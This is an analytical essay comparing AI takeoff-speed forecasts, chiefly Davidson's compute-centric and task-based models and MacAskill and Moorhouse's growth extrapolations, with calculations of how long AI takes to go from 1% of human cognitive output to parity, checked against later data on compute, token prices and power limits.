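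These corrections are small because the feedback they reduce is small. They would matter more if AI were further along in AI research than in other work. That is likely, because so few people do AI research. The main model in Davidson's report assumes that soon after the wake-up, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power runs AI systems that work on software. A one-dimensional model allows this because developers can assign more copies to research even if AI is no better at research than at other work.

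Suppose the AI-to-human ratio in AI research is m times the ratio in the whole economy. Replacing s(1 + a) with s(1 + ma) gives

T = ln[100(k + 0.01ms)/(k + ms)]/k

With c and s at 1, a tenfold lead (m = 10) shortens the interval from 2.10 years to 1.43. If AI already matches human AI researchers when it does 1% of the world's thinking work (m = 100), the interval shrinks to 0.54 years, or about six and a half months. This is another possible way to reach the fast end of Davidson's range, and unlike the earlier one, it doesn't require effective compute to grow 100-fold a year from the start.

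This result depends on research continuing to speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. By economy-wide parity, AI would be doing 100 times as much AI research as people, and software would have to improve about 100 times as fast as people could improve it. Accounting for the rising difficulty of research, with returns of 1.25 as before, lengthens the interval from 0.54 years to just under a year. Without the lead in AI research, the same adjustment changed the interval by 3%.

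Davidson also includes limited computing power as a possible bottleneck on software progress, since AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If research could never go more than ten times as fast as people alone could manage, and there were no other diminishing returns, the interval would be about eight months.

The returns figure of 1.25 depends on an estimate of past spending on software research that Davidson calls shaky. The figure matters most once AI does nearly all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the research effort, while the next doubling takes 1.74 times as much work, so it takes 87% as long as the last. If returns were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before, and software progress would slow down unless developers added chips. Davidson thinks there is about a 65% chance that software progress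 would speed up for a time after AGI. This would make little difference to when AI reaches parity unless AI takes over AI research well before other work.

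## Davidson's task-based model of 2023: AI passes humans on some tasks before others

The Full Takeoff Model, the main model in Davidson's 2023 report, treats thinking work as many tasks that AI becomes able to do at different times. AI might learn to proofread documents long before it can give reliable medical advice. The model's median takeoff of about three years is the time AI takes to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, not from 1% of human output to parity.

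The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the idea with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which water floods a landscape. Each place in the landscape is a task, its height is how hard the task is for AI, and the water covers everything AI can already do. The task-based model has valleys and peaks, whereas in a one-dimensional model all the land would be the same height. Takeoff is the time the water takes to rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak.

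### How the model works

Every task has a weight, which is the total pay people earned for doing it in 2020. It also has a threshold, the amount of effective compute a developer must put into a single training run to produce AI that can do the task. The largest training run so far therefore determines what share of tasks AI can do. Its size is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

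The model advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do, then checks whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks. It then calculates the combined output of people, machines and AI. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, lists three areas of production: goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Research improves chips and algorithms, and economic growth funds bigger training runs. These changes raise the share of tasks AI can do at the next step.

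Two further assumptions speed this up. AI research tasks have somewhat lower thresholds than other work, so when AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of those in AI research. Investment also starts to grow faster (the "wake-up") once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

Davidson's best guess is that, using 2020 algorithms, AI able to do every cognitive task would need a training run of 10^36 calculations, and AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10^32. The largest run up to July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24.

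### The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

The difference between 10^32 and 10^36 is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Davidson calls it the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one calculation) and considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He arrives at four by weighting several kinds of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
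|---|---|---|
| Differences between kinds of task in the training they need | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with more training within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks need training on much longer pieces of work | more than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | about 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

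If training AI to do every task takes 10^36 calculations, and systems trained with 10^27 could not yet do a fifth of all tasks in 2022, the gap must also be less than nine orders of magnitude.

The case for a wide gap is that AI's strengths differ from ours. AI does well where training data are plentiful, where memorising a lot of information helps, or where checking an answer is easier than finding one. An extrapolation of results from OpenAI's GPT models suggested that they would need about 10,000 times more training to master some language tests than others. The *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this gap by a factor of 10 to allow for more efficient training. It then increases it by a factor of 100, because the tests were all chosen to be hard but manageable for current systems, while paid work is more varied.

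Different training methods could widen the gap further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but needed roughly 20,000 times as much training. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's and others need only a language model, their thresholds could differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

Partial automation has stopped far short of full automation before. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. The methods that achieved this did not come close to automating the rest.

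The strongest reason to expect a narrow gap is that automating part of a job is hard. An AI system that can write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan still needs somebody to prepare that plan. Davidson counts a task as "readily" automatable only if a firm could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, which excludes tasks that AI could take over only after a long reorganisation of the office.

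The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a small example with 100 basic tasks, where each job consists of 90 of them. Firms can use AI in a job only once it can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, it takes over almost no jobs for a long while, and then takes over all of them at nearly the same time.

The brain comparisons, which assume a single scale of intelligence, suggest a smaller gap than the comparisons between tasks, so much of the difference between the two models is in the size of the gap. At the initial growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year, a developer would cross a gap of one order of magnitude in 1.4 years and a gap of four in almost six years.

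A wider gap makes takeoff slower but can make full automation arrive earlier. If the requirement for doing every task stays at 10^36, widening the gap lowers the requirement for doing 20% of them, so AI starts helping with research sooner.

### Time from 20% to 100%

Davidson starts with a simple calculation in which only people do research. Developers gain one of the four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training run. The other three come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years.

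| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people do all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, people do all the research | about 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation, best guesses | about 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 2.9 years |

When people do all the research, takeoff is slower in the full model than in the simple calculation because the full model includes more bottlenecks, such as the delay between designing a chip and producing it. Adding AI automation makes takeoff about two and a half times faster.

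Davidson varied all his guesses together to see how much the result depends on them. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the model's code and ran it with 10,000 sets of parameter values, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The median gap in these simulations was 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, because the gap cannot be large when the requirement for full automation is low. This shortened the median takeoff from five years to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortened it to about three.

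The next table gives the resulting distribution of takeoff lengths in years. For example, one in ten simulated takeoffs was shorter than the 10th-percentile value.

| Percentile | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, lower training requirement | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
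| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |

The rise from 20% to 100% takes longer in AI research than in the whole economy because it starts earlier. When AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do most AI research, so progress is already fast when the economy-wide rise begins. The column with a lower training requirement uses a median of about 10^31 calculations for full automation, which many AI safety researchers would find more plausible than 10^36.

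*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a somewhat slower takeoff than Davidson's summary, with a median of 3.6 years rather than 2.9 and AGI in 2045 rather than 2043. These differences are small compared with the spread in the table.

Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and about every ten weeks one year before. As in the one-dimensional equations, AI speeds up its own development mainly after it already does a large part of the work.

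### How much work AI does at each stage

To compare these durations with the time from 1% to parity, we need to know how much AI adds to output when it has automated a given share of tasks. Davidson gives a formula for the lowest and highest possible effects.

Suppose people spread their work evenly over all tasks, and AI then takes over a share x of them. People can now concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. If AI does just as much on each of its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor:

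minimum uplift = 1/(1 − x)

With half of all tasks automated, people do twice as much on the other half, AI keeps up, and output doubles.

Usually AI would do more than keep up, since companies can run many more copies than there are workers. The extra output is less useful because people still limit the remaining tasks. The model represents this with a constant elasticity of substitution, where the elasticity is a number that says how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If y is the output of each task relative to its level before automation, then

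uplift = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative the elasticity is below 1, and scarce tasks hold back the whole. If AI output grows without limit, y^ρ falls to zero for the automated tasks, so only the human tasks contribute to the average. They make up a share 1 − x, and y for each of them is 1/(1 − x). Putting these values into the equation gives

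maximum uplift = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of two-thirds. The exponent is then 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum uplift | Maximum uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 6% | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

In the additive model, parity means an uplift of 2. The task-based model reaches that uplift when AI has automated between 21% and 50% of tasks, depending on how much AI work there is. It reaches an uplift of 1.01, the 1% mark, when AI has automated between 0.3% and 1% of tasks.

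Most of the interval from 1% to parity is over before Davidson's interval begins, at 20% of tasks. By then, AI adds between 25% and 95% to human-only output, so at least 4.6 of the 6.64 doublings from 1% to parity have already happened, and possibly nearly all of them.

His interval also extends far beyond parity. By his best guesses, the computing power available when developers first train AGI could run about ten trillion copies of it, more than a thousand for every person alive. The three-year and half-year-to-two-year estimates therefore cover largely different periods and don't contradict each other.

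Davidson's guesses about AI research are closer to the minimum than to the maximum. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that automating 20% of research tasks would make AI research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. A curve through these two points reaches double the speed at about 45% of tasks. These figures measure the speed of progress, which may grow more slowly than the amount of research work.

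The maximum in the table is too high for the whole economy. In the full model, machines and buildings perform some tasks, so automating all cognitive tasks with the existing equipment raises world output at most about sixfold. Automating half of them therefore can't raise it eightfold. The simple formula fits cognitive work better than it fits the whole economy.

Parity comes much later by Cotra's test, which requires that removing the AIs do more damage than removing the people. With ρ at −0.5, output falls to zero if the people leave while AI still cannot do even one essential task, so parity comes only when AI can do 100% of tasks. In this model, parity therefore comes either near the start of takeoff or at its end, depending on the definition.

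### The time from 1% to parity in the task-based model

The thresholds below 20% in the model's code also give a rough duration for the earlier interval, from an uplift of 1.01 to an uplift of 2. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do its first tasks at 10^30 calculations, 20% of tasks at 10^32, and half of them at about 5 × 10^33. The interval then takes between 2 and 3.6 orders of magnitude, or four to seven years at the simple calculation's average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

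Evidence from AI sales suggests an even wider interval. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites market estimates in which the value AI adds doubled about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. Going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes 4.3 doublings. If each doubling requires ten times as much training, developers would have to increase training by 4.3 orders of magnitude, more than twice as many as in the code. At the same rate of growth, this would take almost nine years. The market estimates are of unknown quality, and the value gained from each tenfold increase in training may rise as AI improves.

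Both calculations give a much longer interval than half a year to two years. They leave out AI's help with research, which would shorten the interval, but they also assume that investment is already growing at its post-wake-up rate. In the one-dimensional model, a better system does more of every kind of work, so output can rise quickly with each improvement. In the task-based model, AI needs extra compute to take on new tasks, and until it has automated a good part of the tasks, those left to humans limit the benefit of running more copies.

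The thresholds below 20% are among the weakest parts of the model. The code derives them from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%, although the easiest and hardest tasks may be largely unrelated. As a result, making the hardest tasks harder makes the easiest ones easier, which it shouldn't. If the requirement for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 while the requirement for 20% stays the same, the requirements for the first few per cent fall and the wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

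### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

The most detailed published review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, argues that Davidson's estimate of the gap is probably too small. Many of the comparisons used as evidence give only a minimum for the gap. Brain size and IQ, for instance, show how much more capacity humans need to go from easy jobs to demanding ones. AI must also do tasks that are easy for people but unusually hard for machines, so its gap should be wider. Averaging several minimums doesn't produce a best estimate, and the reviewer would give more weight to the largest of them.

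The reviewer adds that separate causes can combine to widen the gap. If language tasks differ by four orders of magnitude, and game-like tasks need another four, the easiest and hardest tasks could be eight orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap would take about 18 years in the simple calculation, instead of eight years.

The criticism of the averaging is sound, and Davidson acknowledges that the brain comparisons leave out AI's uneven strengths. But his argument about partly automated jobs points the other way and doesn't depend on those minimum values. He also finds a gap much above five orders of magnitude hard to reconcile with how strongly ability rises with brain size. Given the evidence from 2022, four orders of magnitude was a defensible middle value, though the case for a higher value was better than the case for a lower one.

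Another problem is that the model assumes firms use a system as soon as it can do a task profitably. The report allows for practical difficulties by choosing a smaller gap, but *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a delay and a smaller gap affect the course of takeoff differently. A fixed minimum delay would rule out explosive growth however small the gap, for the reason Ord gives.

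Davidson expects only short delays in adopting AI for AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. He estimates that adoption delays, the effort of collecting data and the slow movement of workers would together make takeoff about 30% longer. He expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of tasks and doing more than 95%. Since the AI-to-human ratio counts work AI actually does, slow adoption would also lengthen the time from 1% to parity.

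The uplift formula assumes that workers move immediately to tasks that AI can't do. If nobody moves, AI that merely matches the output of the people it replaces adds nothing, and even unlimited AI gives an uplift of only 1/(1 − x)^2 with ρ at −0.5. An uplift of 2 would then require AI to do at least 29% of tasks instead of 21%. Davidson thinks this assumption matters most if AI replaces whole jobs, since a person who loses only part of a job can spend more time on the rest.

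The model also doesn't treat training data separately. Davidson notes that some of its logic would apply to data too, because companies can spend more on data and AI can help produce it. But the supply of high-quality data, unlike computing power, was not already doubling every one to three years. If the last tasks require data that takes years to collect, extra chips would not shorten that time.

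### Reasons to expect a faster takeoff

The same reviewer thought takeoff could well be much faster than the model predicts, because a new technique might suddenly make existing systems far more capable. One example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Davidson's model represents every such advance as a gradual saving in computing power, but a technique that lets AI do a new kind of thinking might close most of the gap at once.

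Davidson thought there was about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around human level, worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. Mostly because of such jumps, he raised his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points. His own distribution in the earlier table is therefore wider than the simulated one at the fast end, and delays make it wider at the slow end too.

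Better algorithms may also help large training runs more than small ones. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements comparing transformers, the design behind modern language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The transformers' advantage grew in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 0.18, so it would grow about fivefold across a gap of four orders of magnitude. The model leaves this out because it multiplies computing power by a single figure for algorithms. One such advance would cut about a year and a half from the eight years in the simple calculation.

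Developers could also make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. The reviewer commented on a version of the model with this option switched off, and considered that a serious omission. In his published summary, Davidson lists the option as one reason for his median date of 2043. He thinks it could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and says that including it makes his best-guess date about five years earlier. It would shorten takeoff only if it helped more with the hardest tasks than with the first 20%, which is uncertain.

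### Inputs that have gone out of date

Nobody had tested the model against past data. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* proposed starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. It also proposed looking for surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027.

One such prediction was the wake-up, which the model placed too late. The central scenario put it around 2034, when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. In 2023 Davidson put investment in AI hardware and software in the tens of billions of dollars. The largest technology companies have since raised their spending to hundreds of billions a year, before AI reached the 6% threshold and while the revenue of AI companies is still a small fraction of $3 trillion.

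This most affects takeoffs of less than a year, because they rely on developers putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into their largest training run. When Davidson wrote, developers could still raise that share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected the factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Any increase before AI reaches 20% of tasks leaves less room for later increases that would speed up takeoff.

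The assumed past doubling time for algorithms, two and a half years, errs in the other direction. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* already cited estimates of 10 and 16 months for image recognition, and Davidson suspected that language models were improving at least as quickly. He says a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

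## MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 extrapolation: growth rates before and after parity

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the trends of the early 2020s, whereas Davidson based his growth rates on past returns to research and guesses about future investment. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They expect AI effort to keep growing far faster than human effort both before and after parity. At 25-fold growth a year, AI output would rise from 1% of human output to parity in 1.4 years.

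MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly concerned with the period after parity, when they expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They don't calculate the time from 1% to parity, so the durations below come from putting their growth rates into the constant-growth formula.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine four trends.

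| Trend | Growth per year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4.5-fold | Better systems, or equally good ones that cost less to run |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold | The same |
| Running efficiency | 10-fold | More copies from the same chips |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5-fold | More copies |

The first two rows multiply to 13.5, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to tenfold growth in effective training compute. Multiplying all four rows would count the same progress twice. With ten times as much effective training compute, a developer can build either a better system or an equally good one that costs about a tenth as much to run. The baseline assumes that developers always choose the cheaper system, so the copies never improve. Running efficiency then also grows tenfold, and the number of copies grows by 10 ×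 2.5, or 25-fold a year.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is mostly about prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost about $0.04 per million tokens, 500 times less.

The theoretical support is weaker. In a simple board game, ten times as much training cut the computing power needed during play by a factor of about 15. But under the Chinchilla scaling rule, training compute rises with the square of model size, so tenfold progress in training should cut the computing power needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse give both results in a footnote. With 3.2 in place of 10, AI effort grows eightfold a year and takes 2.2 years to go from 1% of human output to parity.

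The figure for running compute comes largely from Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers keep dividing their chips between training and running models in the same proportion. As a check, they note that the revenue of major AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year while computing power per dollar grew 1.35-fold, which gives growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

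### Better systems as well as more of them

MacAskill and Moorhouse say their baseline is probably an underestimate. It leaves out post-training enhancements, such as better prompting and the use of software tools, which Anthropic informally estimated to add another threefold gain a year. With these included, AI cognitive output would grow 75-fold a year and go from 1% of human output to parity in 1.1 years.

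The baseline also leaves out the option of building smarter systems. In some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although their brains and education differ only modestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is a chess game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

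The chess game is also evidence against the baseline. If tens of thousands of weaker players can't match one Kasparov, then many AI systems that are weaker than human researchers may not do the work of many researchers. Growth in the number of copies would then overstate the growth of useful work until the systems became good enough. The baseline is a safe minimum only for systems that already match the people they are compared with, which is less likely at 1% than at parity.

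MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people tend to use models close to the frontier, so a better system must be worth more to them than extra copies of an old one. Prices support the observation that people use models near the frontier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, while flagship models show almost no steady decline. Models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much as others on average, and customers still buy them. But these buying habits don't show that total output grows more than tenfold, because a customer who has no use for ten copies of last year's model will pay for a better one even if it does only twice as much work.

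### How much faster than human effort

The claim that AI effort grows more than 500 times faster than human effort is based on annual percentage increases. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% increase in human effort. Durations depend on instantaneous growth rates, which are 3.22 per year for AI and 0.039 per year for people. AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 82 times as often.

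MacAskill and Moorhouse write that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. By their way of counting, AI effort would then grow by 24% a year, which is six times the human rate, but it would take about 26 years to rise from 1% of human effort to parity.

### Total effort before and after parity

Total effort accelerates because its growth rate is an average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by their shares of the work. The next table starts at the 1% mark, with AI effort growing 25-fold a year and human effort held constant at 1.

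| Time since the 1% mark | AI effort | Total effort | Growth rate of total effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| 1.4 years (parity) | 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 years | 6.25 | 7.25 | 2.78 |
| 3 years | 156 | 157 | 3.20 |

In the first year after reaching 1% of human output, AI adds the equivalent of about a quarter of the human workforce, and it adds the other three quarters in the next five months. If human effort were growing by 4% a year, AI at the 1% mark would already be adding research effort nearly as fast as the growth in human researchers. Total effort would be growing by about 7% a year instead of 4%, a difference that would be easy to miss for someone who looked only at the total.

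In the paper's example of 100,000 AI researchers, AI takes 1.4 years to match all human researchers and another 2.1 years to match all of humanity.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give a date for AI reaching 1% of human output, because they don't estimate how much research AI was doing in 2025. They think AI is likely to reach parity within two decades and could do so well within one. They base this on how quickly AI's abilities were improving. Another advance in training as large as the one from GPT-2, which was barely coherent, to GPT-4 would take just over four more years. The length of the machine-learning research tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months, which suggested that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. But parity also depends on how many copies of the AI run and how much of the work they do.

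MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect present trends to continue unchanged, and give several scenarios. The last column of this table shows how long the rise from 1% to parity would take at each growth rate.

| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithms | Running compute | AI effort | Time from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next decade, no software feedback | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 1.9 years |
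| Next decade, software feedback | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 2.5-fold | 50-fold | 1.2 years |
| Decade after parity, conservative | none | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Decade after parity, aggressive | 2-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 25-fold | 1.4 years |

These figures are ten-year averages, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that much of the growth might come in a short burst. The conservative scenario assumes that AI reaches parity only after power shortages have stopped training runs from getting bigger. In that case, growth would probably have slowed before parity too, so 2.9 years is a better guide than 1.4 to the time from 1% to parity.

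A century of progress in a decade requires much less growth than any of these scenarios. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. If AI effort also doubled each year before parity, it would take 6.6 years to rise from 1% to parity. Growth could therefore slow enough to make this interval several times longer and still produce a century of progress in a decade.

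*The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post by one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's colleagues at Forethought, points out that even tripling every year, far below current trends, amounts to a nearly 60,000-fold increase in a decade. At that rate, AI cognitive output would take more than four years to grow from 1% of human output to parity.

### Growth in computing power since 2025

The paper's hardware figures have held up well. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year, slightly above the paper's 4.5-fold.

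Estimates of how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing depend on the period and the companies included. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of chips from all major designers grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, faster than Nvidia's long-run trend, and that it tripled in 2025. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown only 2.5-fold a year. A stock's growth rate eventually settles at that of the sales that feed it, so 2.5 is the better figure for the next few years. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted a slightly lower figure, 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

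The choice among these figures hardly affects the result. With running efficiency growing tenfold a year, going from 1% to parity takes 1.5 years if running compute grows 2.25-fold a year and 1.3 years if it grows 3.3-fold.

There is more doubt about whether these figures measure the right thing. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* counts the operations per second that chips can theoretically perform, and includes chips that companies have received but may not have switched on yet. Running an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, an index that includes these factors grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore improving faster at running agents than the usual measure shows.

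### Prices and running efficiency

Running efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI found that between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, and Epoch was unsure whether they would continue.

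Replacing the tenfold figure in the multiplication with these figures would count chip improvements twice, because better chips both lower token prices and add to growth in running compute. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in the work each dollar buys avoids this. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on them grows about 1.7-fold. With prices falling tenfold a year, AI output then grows 17-fold rather than 25-fold, and the interval lasts 1.6 years instead of 1.4. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents isn't a separate factor, because its effect should also appear in prices.

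A bigger problem is that models with the same benchmark score can differ in usefulness. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Sixteen months later, Llama 3.1 8B achieved the same score for $0.10, a 375-fold price drop. But Llama scored 71% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%, so it was not a substitute for GPT-4 in general. The paper's own 500-fold price drop depends on the same Llama model and on a single benchmark.

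Prices also fall when sellers accept lower profits, even though their chips do no more work. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that prices fell much more slowly for models that anyone may download and run than for all models together. The post suggests that competition from the downloadable models may have pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones.

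More recent data show a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate changes in price from changes in quality across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, each model's list price fell by only about 7% a year. At constant quality, prices fell 1.6-fold a year, because new models offered more ability for similar money. Epoch's much larger figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas this index reflects the prices of models in general. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gains more than the index shows.

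### From cheaper tokens to cheaper work

Price per token is also the wrong measure if a task now takes more tokens. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and agents repeatedly reread files and their own earlier work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares three kinds of programming work and finds that agent tasks are exceptionally expensive, mainly because of the text the agents have to read. The researchers ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems. Token use varied widely between problems, and it varied most between runs on the most expensive problems.

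A better measure is the cost of a correct result. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the improvement on advanced benchmarks has required costlier models, so scores are a misleading guide to what a dollar buys. The paper cites estimates that the "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of one correct answer, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition maths problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder problems of AIME 2024. Two tests are not enough to establish a pattern, but the AIME figure is well below even the slowest fall that Epoch found in the price per token.

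The next table applies each of these rates to spending that grows 1.7-fold a year.

| Evidence | Fall in price per year | Growth of AI output per year | Time from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4 level on science questions | 40-fold | 67-fold | 1.1 years |
| Cost of a correct answer, MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 41-fold | 1.2 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | 9-fold | 15-fold | 1.7 years |
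| Cost of a correct answer, AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.7 years |
| *The Price of Intelligence*, whole market | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 4.6 years |

The paper's 1.4 years is towards the fast end of this range, and two to three years fits the evidence better. AI can't reach parity through easy work alone, and on hard problems the cost of a correct result seems to fall by a factor of about three a year, close to the 3.2 that the scaling rule predicts for running efficiency. The whole-market figure is probably too pessimistic, since anyone who wanted as much AI work as possible would look for the cheapest adequate model. The main reason to expect a shorter interval is that all five rows hold quality constant, and output can grow more than these prices suggest if better systems make new kinds of work possible.

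### Limits on power and chips

Rapid growth in the number of copies requires more electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, while power consumption doubled. Performance per watt therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year, and hardware growth would slow to that rate if the supply of power stopped increasing. Going from 1% to parity would then take 1.8 years if software still improved running efficiency tenfold a year, or 4.5 years if efficiency improved at the rate implied by AIME 2024.

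Companies already plan around the shortage. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems, now rates hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt at acceptable speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that electrical power will limit training. They estimate that the largest training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before this and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. Algorithms could keep improving after that. In their post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that a century of progress in a decade remains likely even if computing power stops growing completely and algorithms improve more slowly. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, as in their conservative scenario, and nothing else grew, AI would take five years to rise from 1% to parity.

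Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If AI goes from 1% to parity in 1.4 years, most of the data centres it uses at parity must already be under construction when it reaches 1%. Investors who only become convinced at that point would add little capacity before parity.

A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's spending on computing power at fourfold a year. Epoch's article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* points out that this can't last, because once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their growth depends on total production. Annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

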